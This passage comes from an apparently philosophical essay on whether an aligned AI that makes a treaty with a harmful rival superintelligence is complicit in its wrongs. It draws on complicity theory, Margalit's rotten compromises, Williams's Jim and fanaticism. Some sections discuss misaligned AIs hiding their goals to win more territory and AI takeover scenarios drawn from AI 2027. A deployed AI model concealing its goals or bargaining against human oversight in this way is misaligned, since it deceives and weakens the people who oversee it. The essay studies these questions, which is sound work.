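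A special duty can make standing by much worse. Lepora and Goodin compare a lifeguard with other strong swimmers who do nothing while somebody drowns. The others may all be to blame, but the lifeguard is more to blame. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, a person with a legal duty to prevent a crime can even be an accomplice if they make no proper effort to prevent it and have the purpose of promoting or facilitating it.

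Whoever built the rival may have a duty of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a woman who has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. If she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, though normally she ought to save five people rather than one. OpenBrain built Agent-4, so its failure to stop Agent-4 would be harder to excuse than a bystander's. It is less to blame than the woman because it didn't mean to build a dangerous AI, but it was careless.

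Recognising the rival's title can have effects when other parties act on it, though it may make no difference if nobody else is listening. In the camps, calling the killers refugees gave them legal protection. A US ambassador proposed that Rwanda's new government share power with the killers' exiled leaders, which Lepora and Goodin class as condoning. An aligned AI that declared a torturer the rightful owner of a galaxy might persuade others not to intervene. Judging by Kutz's example of the lawyers, this could be complicity even if the others wouldn't have intervened anyway. The AI could say something more limited, such as that it won't attack, without saying that the rival has any right to be there.

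Handing over territory is a clearer contribution, because the rival will use the matter and energy to create the beings it harms. The handover comes just before the wrong and may be impossible to reverse. How central it is to the wrong depends on whether the aligned side could have kept the territory. Giving up a galaxy that the rival had no means of reaching contributes far more than giving up one that it would certainly have taken.

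A more lenient view draws on Jeff McMahan, who argues that withdrawing your own protection counts as allowing harm, rather than doing it, if the protection needs your continuing effort. In his example, a man's accountant is about to give away a tenth of the man's income by mistake, which would save lives in a poor village. The man phones to stop the payment, so he lets the villagers die but doesn't kill them. An aligned AI that stops defending a distant border might be in the same position. The comparison seems less convincing if the AI also transfers working factories and power stations, since that goes well beyond withdrawing a defence.

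The last act is helping to build an enforcer that keeps others out. In another of McMahan's examples, somebody jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy takes it away. Although the enemy didn't start the fire or push anyone, McMahan counts this as doing harm because the net was somebody else's and was ready to work without further help. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is usually no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who takes it away.

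An aligned AI that promises not to attack a harmful rival withholds only its own help from the rival's victims, but a treaty enforcer also stops others from helping. Consensus-1, the jointly built AI that enforces the treaties in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, would stop later generations who had never agreed to the treaty, and presumably strangers too, if it could. For example, the Super Happies in *Three Worlds Collide* want to rescue the Babyeaters' children, and an enforcer guarding the Babyeaters' space would block them.

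Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Samuel Rickless thinks that people in all such cases only allow harm, and that the enemy's malice misleads us. An aligned AI has no malice, so on this view it might be no worse than a firefighter who moves the net to save five other people. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland take a middle position, that people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a safeguard than to avoid standing by, but less than to avoid doing harm directly.

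The enforcer does badly on almost every criterion in Lepora and Goodin's list. It operates while the suffering is happening, and its designers try to make it impossible to reverse. If rescuers would otherwise have come, it is central to the suffering that follows. The aligned AI also helps make the plan rather than just accepting it. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 runs on most of the computer chips on both sides, so the aligned side would continually supply part of the enforcer's computing power. The UN refugee agency made a similar mistake when it let militia leaders choose the camp police, although it could at least have dismissed them.

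### Why the treaty needs a guard

An aligned AI might prefer to promise peace without an enforcer. But a harmful rival would have little reason to trust the promise, because if the aligned side later became much stronger, it would have a powerful moral reason to break its word and free the victims. The rival can foresee this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and the aligned AI's good values make it worse. A paperclip maximizer with mindless factories has less to fear, because an aligned AI might want back the galaxies it ceded but would have no victims to rescue. Harmful rivals are therefore the most likely to insist on a strong enforcer, even though they are the worst ones to protect.

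The enforcer that stops rescuers also protects humanity from the rival, so it doesn't only contribute to harm. The aligned side might prefer an enforcer that restrains the rival and leaves rescuers free, but the rival would be very unlikely to agree. Greater distance between the two sides could still reduce the complicity, since the aligned side doesn't have to block a rescue that would take too long to arrive. So could a treaty that lets escaped victims leave the rival's territory. Promising to return them would be much worse than promising not to cross the border, because the aligned AI would be helping to keep them captive.

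### Can one be complicit in waste?

Lepora and Goodin hold that the badness of a contribution comes from the wrong it contributes to. They imagine a scientist who sells the same essential bomb component to two governments. The first tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the second drops its bomb on thousands of civilians. The scientist did the same thing both times, but the second sale is worse. A rival that turns empty galaxies into paperclips is like the first government, so ceding resources to it does not make one complicit if it wrongs nobody.

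Someone with a linear view of value may still think that ceding the galaxies was a terrible decision, but the aligned AI's fault would then be waste rather than complicity. It controlled the galaxies on humanity's behalf and gave them away for too little, much as a trustee might sell a family's land for a fraction of its value. The trustee has wronged the family even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. On a linear view, the amount lost could be much larger than the harm done by a mildly harmful rival.

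One can be complicit in waste if it wrongs somebody. If the camp leaders had thrown the refugees' food into a lake, they would have wronged the people who needed it, even if no soldier ate any of it. An agency that knowingly kept supplying the food would have contributed to that wrong. Similarly, a rival could wrong existing people by making paperclips from resources they needed to live. It is much less clear whether the rival can wrong people who will never exist as a result.

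A treaty with a rival whose goal is merely worthless can still involve other wrongs. A paperclip maximizer might use robots that feel fear, and an aligned AI that knowingly ceded resources for this would contribute to their suffering. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2's goal of endless research may be harmless, but its deal with Safer-4 includes the coup in China. If the coup is wrong and Safer-4 helps to plan it, Safer-4 is a conspirator, which Lepora and Goodin consider worse than being complicit.

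### When refusing would leave more victims

An aligned AI might defend a deal with a torturer by saying that more minds would have suffered if it had refused. In the small model of war and bargaining, that claim is never true of a plain division of space, because the rival won't accept less territory than it expects to get by fighting. The aligned AI gains from such a deal only by getting more space for good things.

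The second AI Futures Project scenario would look much worse on this measure. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 had wanted something harmful and had only a 10% chance of taking over, giving them 75% of space would have created at least seven and a half times as much suffering, on average, as refusing. Elara-3 could reply that a war might kill billions of people on Earth. That is a powerful reason to avoid one, and humanity may owe more to people who are already alive. But counting victims could still favor refusing, because the minds in the rival's galaxies could vastly outnumber everyone on Earth.

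The defence works better if the rival gives up some of the harm. In the earlier example of a rival that values an imitation a fifth as much as the real thing, the best deal gives it imitations in 75% of space and real victims in the other 25%. A war would leave it with real victims in 40% of space on average, so an aligned AI that accepted the deal would reduce the suffering by more than a third. The defence also works if the rival dislikes risk enough to settle for less space than it expects from a war.

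On Lepora and Goodin's account, the aligned AI is complicit even in a deal like this, because it knowingly contributes to the suffering in the remaining 25%. But making the deal may well be the right thing to do, and the aligned AI may deserve no blame if the alternative is to lose everything. Only a concession that contributes nothing to the harm, such as leaving a rival alone in territory it already holds, can avoid complicity altogether.

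The aid workers in Rwanda also had a better defense than the aligned AI, because the people harmed by their compromise also benefited from it. The militias were using the same people the agencies treated for cholera as a shield. Under a treaty, humanity gets peace and galaxies, while the minds in the rival's territory get nothing. The aligned AI would have a better answer to the charge if it used some of its gains to help them, perhaps by offering the rival extra galaxies in exchange for fewer real victims, or for letting the existing ones go.

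## Are some compromises wrong whatever they achieve?

Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as one consideration among others, so an accomplice to something terrible may still have done the right thing. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that a few agreements, which he calls rotten compromises, are so bad that people should refuse them without weighing the benefits. If he is right, an aligned AI might have to turn down a treaty with a harmful rival even if the terms were good.

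### What makes a compromise rotten

Hoover's review *On compromise and rotten compromise* (2010) quotes the definition of a rotten compromise in Margalit's book as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime". A regime is inhuman if it combines cruelty with humiliation. The lectures that led to the book, *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006), define cruelty as a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress, and humiliation as treating humans as non-humans. Both must be systematic and permanent. A deal that contributes to humiliation without cruelty is "indecent" but not rotten.

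The book's introduction, which appeared in German in *Über Kompromisse* (2011), gives the example of King Leopold II of Belgium. In 1884 and 1885 France and the United States recognised his rule over the Congo in return for trading advantages. His regime enslaved the population and killed about half of it, eight to ten million people. The victims of a rotten compromise usually have no say in it. When Britain, France and Italy let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, none of the four powers let the Czechoslovaks present their case.

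Margalit otherwise strongly favours compromise, and will accept considerable injustice for the sake of peace. He thinks people should judge other kinds of deal case by case. Some are foolish, as when Native Americans sold Manhattan in 1624 for goods worth 60 guilders. Others exploit the weaker side. Even these may be justified if the alternatives are worse.

He treats inhuman regimes differently because he thinks morality concerns how people should treat one another simply as humans. A regime that treats some humans as non-humans therefore attacks the assumption on which every moral rule depends. He concludes that people must defend morality by refusing to help such a regime, even if that means giving up peace. This doesn't quite follow, because an agreement with an inhuman regime might leave fewer people living under one, and it is hard to see how that would undermine morality.

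### How absolute is the rule?

Margalit allows exceptions, but his wording varies. In the lectures he first says that people should avoid rotten compromises "come what may", then admits that this is an overstatement and allows one if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. He is stricter in the book's introduction, where he says that rotten compromises are never justified, only excusable at best, and asks readers to take the ban very literally.

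Another exception concerns how soon the wrong will end. The US Constitution allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required free states to return escaped slaves. Margalit asks whether its framers could have believed in good faith that the union would end slavery sooner, and within a generation. He calls this the desert-generation test, after the Israelites who died in the desert before their children reached the Promised Land. People may sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody may impose that sacrifice on them.

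Starr explains in *Cockroaches and Compromise* that the Constitution fails the test because a later ban on importing slaves would do nothing for people who were already enslaved. Margalit compares slavery to a cockroach in a bowl of soup, which spoils all the soup, whereas a fly in the ointment can be picked out. A treaty enforced by Consensus-1 would fail the test much more badly, since it is meant to last as long as there are galaxies to divide. A mind on a fast enough computer might also live through a lifetime of misery in a day.

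Margalit makes some allowance for coercion too. Asked after his talk about deals with oppressive regimes that have nuclear weapons, he said such a deal might be acceptable if the weapons amounted to a threat, but not otherwise. He said he had no recipe, and added, "If it's coercive, you do what you do." Elara-3 could probably claim this excuse, because its rivals control biological weapons when it signs its treaty, but an aligned AI that was under no threat and only wanted more galaxies could not.

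The rule is hardest to apply when a regime already exists. Margalit defends Churchill's wartime alliance with Stalin because he thinks Hitler's regime attacked morality itself and Stalin's did not. But he condemns the Yalta agreement of 1945, partly because it accepted Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe. The philosopher John Gray points out in The New York Review of Books that Soviet troops had already occupied Poland and the Allies could do nothing about it. Margalit objects that the agreement made the occupation legitimate.

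A reviewer in Commonweal therefore asks what "maintain" means. If recognising an inhuman regime helps to maintain it, any treaty with one is rotten, including the alliance that Margalit defends. The reviewer suspects the rule really means avoiding deals with inhuman regimes unless the deals help to fight worse ones. The theologian Nigel Biggar is more lenient in *Compromise*, and thinks going along with cruelty isn't wrong for somebody who is powerless to stop it. So if a torturer already held a galaxy that nobody could take back, Biggar might let an aligned AI accept this in a treaty, but Margalit probably would not.

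### Torture, distorted humans and paperclips

Margalit bases morality on belonging to humanity "in the sense of belonging to the human species". Taken literally, this leaves out every digital mind. But he was writing about governments and their subjects, and his reasoning points towards a broader rule. Gillot-Assayag's *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise* says he rejects Kant's idea that people deserve respect because they are rational, since it excludes those who are less rational. It would be odd to avoid that mistake and then exclude a simulated person for running on a computer. Suppose, then, that the rule covers any mind that can suffer much as people do.

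A rival that torments such minds as an end in itself easily meets both conditions, because it causes pain wilfully and treats its victims as raw material. A treaty that gives the rival empty galaxies also establishes an inhuman regime, which Margalit considers much worse than maintaining one. The framers of the Constitution inherited slavery, whereas the aligned AI would be agreeing to torture before there were any victims.

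It may also matter who the rival is. Margalit thinks the Munich agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it, and that agreeing to the same demand from a democratic German government would not have been. A pact with a sign-flipped AI might be rotten for the same reason, even if it covered only harmless things.

Distorted humans are harder to classify. The AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example makes minds that suffer from depression, but doesn't want them to suffer. The AI might still be cruel, since it could know about their pain and keep making them. The office creatures in the race ending of *AI 2027* may not suffer, but breeding humanlike beings to approve of everything looks like humiliation. Gillot-Assayag points out that if humiliation is a feeling, it depends on a person's values. Some people in the American South felt humiliated by desegregation. A creature that approves of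 everything presumably never feels humiliated. If humiliation isn't a feeling, somebody has to decide what dignity requires for a being that is no longer quite human.

A rival that makes paperclips without using any minds treats no one cruelly and humiliates no one. Giving it galaxies may be as foolish as selling Manhattan for 60 guilders, but it would be an ordinary bad bargain rather than a compromise that is wrong whatever it achieves.

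| What the rival makes | Cruelty | Humiliation | Verdict on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds to torment | Yes | Yes | Rotten |
| Minds that are ill by mistake | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Contented office creatures | No | Probably | Indecent at worst |
| Paperclips, without any minds | No | No | Permitted, though perhaps a bad bargain |

On this view, the torturer and the paperclip maximizer differ in kind. Ceding all 20 billion reachable galaxies for paperclips would not be a rotten compromise, but ceding one planet for permanent torture would. Peace could justify allowing the paperclips, while only preventing much worse cruelty could justify allowing the torture.

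Anyone who accepts Margalit's account of morality has grounds for drawing this line. A classical utilitarian doesn't accept it and will still measure both concessions on the same scale. Hoover also complains that most of Margalit's examples are cases where people already agree on the verdict, which hides how hard the rule is to apply. People disagree about the near misses.

### Jim and the captives

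On average, a plain division of space gives a torturer at least as much territory as a war would, so by that measure the treaty prevents no cruelty and doesn't qualify for Margalit's exception. But if the aligned AI refuses a rotten compromise, the rival may win the war that follows and fill all of space with victims. Someone who cares most about avoiding that outcome could argue that the treaty does qualify.

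The objection is stronger if the rival offers to do less harm. In an earlier example, a rival accepted imitations in most of space and kept real victims in only 25% of it. If an aligned AI refused this offer because it didn't want to be complicit, it would be sacrificing a great many victims.

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. (He isn't the Jim in Lepora and Goodin's example.) Their captain offers Jim the honour of shooting one captive. If Jim does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, one of the captain's men, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

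Utilitarians think it is obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams thought he probably should, but found it far from obvious. Utilitarians hold Jim as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes. Williams replied that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. If Jim refuses, the captives die because other people choose to kill them, and Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim brings about their deaths through Pedro. Biggar makes a similar point about Yalta when he puts most of the blame on Stalin for what happened to the Soviet citizens whom the Allies sent home.

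The case for shooting is that nineteen people live and the one who dies would have died anyway. If Jim refuses because he can't bear to be a killer, he seems to value his peace of mind above nineteen lives. Williams took this charge seriously and later called it "moral self-indulgence". He answered that a person can refuse an act because of what the act is, without thinking about their own virtue.

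The aligned AI's choice is easier than Jim's in one respect, because the AI wouldn't torment anybody itself, but it is harder in others. Jim acts once and nineteen people walk free, whereas a treaty that only divides space frees nobody and leaves the victims where they are permanently. The captives can also tell Jim what they want, but the rival's victims may not exist yet. The offer to use imitations is much more like the captain's offer to Jim, and the case for accepting it seems about as strong as the case for Jim shooting.

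Philosophers disagree about whether someone who accepts such an offer has done anything wrong. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) uses the term "dirty compromises" for those that people ought to make despite the wrong they involve. Biggar finds this paradoxical. He thinks that if accepting is right, it can't also be wrong, and that the person who accepts should feel regret but not guilt.

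Biggar does require that a good compromise suspend a moral aim rather than abandon it. He defends the Peace of Vereeniging, which ended the Second Boer War in 1902, on this basis. The British let the defeated Boer republics decide what rights black Africans would have, but hoped to return to the issue later. Most black South Africans could not vote in a national election until 1994, so such hopes may not be worth much. A treaty that blocked rescuers forever would fail even Biggar's test, because it would abandon the aim of rescue.

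### When the rival knows the answer in advance

Refusing might look better if the rival knew about it before making its demands. If the captain had arrested the captives only because he enjoyed making visitors shoot people, and he knew that visitors always refused, he would have had no reason to arrest anyone. But in Williams's story he was going to kill the captives anyway, so the only effect of a known policy of refusing would have been nineteen more deaths.

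A paperclip maximizer gains nothing by threatening to create suffering if it knows the aligned AI will never give in, and it would rather be making paperclips. A firm refusal may also influence a rival that wants suffering but would accept a substitute. If accepting imitation victims would serve its goals as well as fighting would, it has a reason to stop demanding real ones. If it values imitations less than what it expects from fighting, the refusal leads to war.

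Margalit describes a bargaining tactic that works this way. In 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, told the Israeli parliament that his country's soil was sacred and not open to bargaining. The gamble succeeded, but Margalit warns that such a claim is very hard to take back, so the tactic can also end in deadlock and war. The National's *Let's not make a deal* reports Margalit's view, which is impossible to check, that it would have been better to try to influence Stalin by refusing to compromise with him.

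The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whose criticism Starr discusses, consider Margalit's one-generation limit arbitrary. They would generally accept a compromise that improves on the status quo. Starr agrees that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. But Starr thinks a leader should tremble before signing an agreement that lets an inhuman regime continue, and that open-ended criteria don't make leaders tremble.

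A strict rule against rotten compromises also has a strategic advantage. If the aligned AI accepts them to prevent much worse cruelty, a rival can threaten much worse cruelty to make its original demand acceptable. Margalit's exception protects victims from a rival that was going to harm them anyway, but it could encourage threats from rivals that had no such plans. An aligned AI would have to decide which danger was greater before it knew what its rivals would ask for.

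### What the victims are owed

Another reply to the charge that people refuse only to keep their own consciences clean draws on Frances Kamm, who argues that limits on what we may do to people come from the status of the people we might harm. On this view, Jim should hesitate because the man in front of him has a claim not to be killed, and Jim's conscience is irrelevant. Margalit's desert-generation test similarly protects people from having their lives sacrificed for somebody else's future.

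This reply is weaker in Jim's case than it first appears, because the captives are begging him to shoot one of them. They can give up their claims, and each has a good reason to, since he has a nineteen in twenty chance of survival if Jim accepts the offer and picks at random. The rival's victims haven't agreed to anything, and a plain division of space doesn't improve their chances.

It is less clear why respect for victims should ever require an aligned AI to accept more of them. Kamm's answer is roughly that if we were allowed to harm one person to save two others from the same harm, everybody would have the lower status of someone who may be used that way. That is a good reason not to hand existing people over to the rival in exchange for peace. It is less convincing if the rival will create victims either way and the aligned AI can only affect how many. All of them would have the same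 claim not to be tormented, and more of those claims would be violated if the aligned AI refused the deal.

The aligned AI could also offer a truce instead of a permanent peace. It would stop fighting for a time without recognising the rival's right to its victims or promising never to rescue them. This would satisfy Biggar's condition, and perhaps the desert-generation test if the truce was short. But the rival would know that the aligned AI might use the time to prepare a rescue, so it would probably agree only if it expected to gain more from the delay than the aligned AI would.

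## What if it is unclear which kind of rival one faces?

An aligned AI can't apply Margalit's rule, or work out how much space to insist on, without some idea of what the rival wants. The rival may be hiding its goal, or the goal may change after both sides have agreed to the compromise. People could also know exactly what the rival will build and still disagree about whether it is bad.

### A reason to look harmless

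In the small model, with even odds and a fifth of everything at risk, Nash's bargaining solution gives a paperclip maximizer 50% of space and a torturer with *h* = 9 only 41%. The torturer can therefore gain 9% of space by posing as a paperclip maximizer. If the aligned AI believes the torturer and accepts an even split, the deal is worth −4.0 to the aligned AI, worse than the −3.2 it could have expected from a war.

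Asking the rival what it wants won't help much, because both kinds would give the same answer. Fearon notes that statements can affect some negotiations even when the speaker loses nothing by making them, and that reputation can matter when the parties expect to meet again in similar situations. But the rival has little reason to protect its reputation if the treaty divides the universe once and for all.

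The aligned AI can't learn much by varying the size of its offer either. In the usual case, which Powell describes, a state that offers more is more likely to avoid war, so a refusal can reveal something about the other side. But in the small model, a torturer and a paperclip maximizer both expect 40% of space from a war, and both accept any offer of more than that.

The aligned AI would learn more by offering its rival a choice between 50% of space with no minds allowed in it and 41% with no such restriction. A paperclip maximizer with mindless factories should take the larger share, and a torturer should take the smaller one. This works only if somebody can enforce the ban, since otherwise the torturer would take the 50% and break it.

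A different policy can reverse which rival has an incentive to lie. If the aligned AI rewards torturers for replacing their victims with imitations, a paperclip maximizer can gain by claiming that it had been planning to torture people.

Some ideas for making deals with early AIs would make it easier for an AI to hide its goals. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay points out that negotiating is riskier for an AI than for people, because they may learn its secrets while it forgets the conversation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests telling even aligned AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that taking part doesn't reveal whether an AI is misaligned. One reader also suggests converting every offer into money, so that an AI could negotiate whatever its goal was. These seem sensible ways to persuade a wary AI to negotiate, but money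 is as useful to an AI that wants victims as to one that wants paperclips.

### Goals that change after the signing

Even an honest rival may not know what it will want later. The *taxonomy* predicts that both people and early misaligned AIs will be very unsure what those AIs would value after reflection. Forethought makes a comparison about human moral views that helps explain why. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. The comparison also seems to apply to any AI still working out what its goal means.

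A small risk that the rival's goal will change also adds up under a permanent treaty. If a rival has a one-in-a-million chance each century of permanently turning to torture, its chance of never doing so over a billion years is less than one in 20,000. A superintelligence would try hard to preserve its goal and might keep the risk far lower, but the treaty would depend on its success.

Some goals are safer to get slightly wrong than others. If a paperclip maximizer makes a mistake when it builds its successor, the successor will probably want some other pointless object. A similar mistake by a rival that makes contented minds is more dangerous, because a small change in the design could make those minds miserable.

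### Averaging the harm rate

In the small model, the value of a deal and the value of a war are both linear in *h*, so an aligned AI that is unsure of *h* can use the expected value of *h* in the rule for the smallest acceptable share. This assumes that value is linear in resources and that the odds and destructiveness of a war don't depend on the kind of rival. If a rival is 99% likely to have worthless goals (*h* = 0) and 1% likely to have *h* = 100, the expected *h* is 1, and the smallest acceptable share rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

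The calculation should average the harm across the two cases first, and only then find the smallest acceptable share. That share is 0.40 against the worthless rival alone and about 0.60 against the harmful one alone. Averaging these two shares, weighted by probability, gives 0.402, which barely reflects the harmful rival even though that unlikely case would bring enormous harm.

The average can also include disagreement about ethics, but less neatly. The office creatures in the race ending of *AI 2027* may have a negative *h* on a view that values contentment and a positive *h* on one that values freedom, and learning more about the creatures may not settle which figure is right. Averaging the two figures assumes that humanity's own use of a galaxy is worth the same on both views, which is the equal-stakes assumption that Forethought criticises.

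### When a tiny probability takes over

Suppose that *h* is 20 million with a probability of one in a million, and that the rival is otherwise harmless. The expected *h* is then 20, and the smallest acceptable share is just above 59%. If the rival demands 41% of space instead of 40%, the aligned AI should go to war, even though the rival almost certainly wants only paperclips.

This looks absurd, and is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains the idea by comparing a guaranteed Utopia with a tiny chance of something even better, a Mega Utopia. According to fanaticism, the gamble is better, however small the chance, as long as Mega Utopia is good enough. The same reasoning applies to avoiding terrible outcomes.

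Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems well worth making. But after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die that night.

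Anyone who refuses the final ticket must either reject one of the exchanges, however much longer a life it offers, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call the first response timidity. Timidity about suffering seems even worse, because it can mean preferring a risk of vastly more suffering to a very slightly larger risk of much less suffering.

One way to be timid is to set a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become any less bad. Such a limit can also make the badness of torture in the rival's galaxies depend on how much suffering has already occurred in places nobody can reach. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let remote events, including some in ancient Egypt, affect their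 choices today. He thinks implications like this are a reason to accept fanaticism.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is unclear which ones to ignore. A rival might have any of a thousand harmful goals, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000 would exclude all of them, although together they amount to a 1% chance of harm. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some total probability, except to break ties. With a limit of 0.1%, most of that 1% would still count and the one-in-a-million chance would not. They still find it implausibly timid.

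A third reply is that the tiny probabilities cancel out. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens astronomical harm. Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), is that paying might forfeit equally extreme rewards that nobody has mentioned. Similarly, a supposed paperclip maximizer might secretly want to create bliss. But Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says, of infinite values, that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if such chances cancelled exactly in every case. They seem particularly unlikely to cancel here, because a torturer has a reason to hide its goal, while an AI that wanted to create bliss would have every reason to advertise it.

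*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends a middle position, on which rational people may differ in how they respond to extreme risks, but in practice must often go by expected value and so sometimes give great weight to small probabilities. This seems a reasonable view for an aligned AI to take, but the AI might still have trouble with moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it handles that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a fanatical theory will make it fanatical too.

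The problem is less serious for the treaty than it first appears. A 1% chance of a harmful rival isn't tiny by the standards of this debate, so it would still count under most of these replies. But if Carl Shulman is right that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, an *h* of 20 million would require either an ethical view that gives suffering enormous extra weight or a humanity that wasted nearly all its space. And if the aligned AI can get 60% of space, the rival gets no more than it would expect from a war, so the deal is better than war by 0.20 however large *h* is.

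### Why resemblance is a poor guide

A misaligned AI whose values are close to human values can do more harm than one whose values are very different, even though people might feel safer with it. However, the *taxonomy* guesses that early misaligned AIs would be better partners than later ones, partly because their values may be more human-like.

Brian Tomasik gives a human example on the website Reducing Suffering. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and the custom has become a business. Buddhist organisations have ordered birds in bulk from retailers, and hunters have waited to recapture the birds as soon as they were released. Without people who cared about the birds, nobody would have trapped them for this purpose.

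Suppose a near-miss rival wants to create happy minds. It has a 70% chance of succeeding, in which case its galaxies are half as good as human ones (*h* = −0.5), and a 30% chance of creating miserable minds instead (*h* = 2). Its expected *h* is 0.25, so the smallest acceptable share is 44%, compared with 40% for a harmless paperclip maximizer. The near-miss rival is therefore worse on average than the paperclip maximizer, even though it will probably turn out better.

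A rival with similar values may also be harder to trade with. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because they agree that nobody can worship both deities at once. By contrast, somebody who values only bliss and somebody who values only wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

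An AI that insists on its own distorted version of a human being may be as stubborn as Annie and Bob, even if it talks about love and dignity. A strange goal doesn't guarantee safety either, because pursuing it can cause suffering as a by-product.

### What each safeguard would have to detect

| Safeguard | What somebody would have to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the rival before signing | Its real goal | The goal may change |
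| Inspecting its territory | Minds that suffer | Nobody may know which minds these are |
| Transferring space in stages | Harm in the early stages | The rival can wait |
| Terms that lapse if harm is found | Harm, at any time | Somebody has to take the space back |

Inspecting the rival before signing is valuable if the aligned AI can use the results to prevent harm, for example by demanding imitations. If it can only use them to ask for a different share, it does no better on average than if it had used the expected *h*. Under Nash's solution, the aligned AI ends up 0.10 better off than in a war whether it faces a paperclip maximizer or a torturer.

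Inspectors in the rival's territory might find it easier to enforce a ban on large computers than a ban on suffering. Running minds takes energy, which the inspectors could look for. But a tiny fraction of one star's energy would be enough for trillions of minds, so they would need to be very thorough. DeepCent-2 would also need its computers for research, and would presumably demand a lot of extra space in exchange for giving them up.

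The *taxonomy* suggests making short deals that the parties can renew after checking in with each other, and giving only part of the agreed compensation in advance. The parties to a treaty could similarly hand over a few galaxies at a time. But a patient torturer could behave well until it had received the last of them. If that took a thousand years and it then had a billion years to do as it liked, the delay would take up only about a millionth of its time. To deter it, the stages would have to last for a large part of the treaty.

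Terms that lapse if anyone finds harm would also cover a goal that changes later. The treaty would have to define harm in advance, despite the disagreement about ethics. A neutral enforcer would have to judge each case, because the aligned side would gain territory from a guilty verdict. Distance would delay the penalty. If the torture was in a galaxy ten million light-years away and help had to come from here, it would last at least 20 million years, since news of it would have to reach us before help could set out. An honest paperclip maximizer might also ask for more space to offset the risk of losing its territory.

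The *taxonomy* also discusses concessions that the recipient can't use for other goals, which could avoid the need to identify the rival's goal. Instead of giving a supposed paperclip maximizer 40% of space, the aligned AI could keep the territory and make the paperclips itself. A torturer posing as one would have no use for the paperclips. A real paperclip maximizer might accept, but it would then have to check that the aligned AI was still making paperclips a billion years later.
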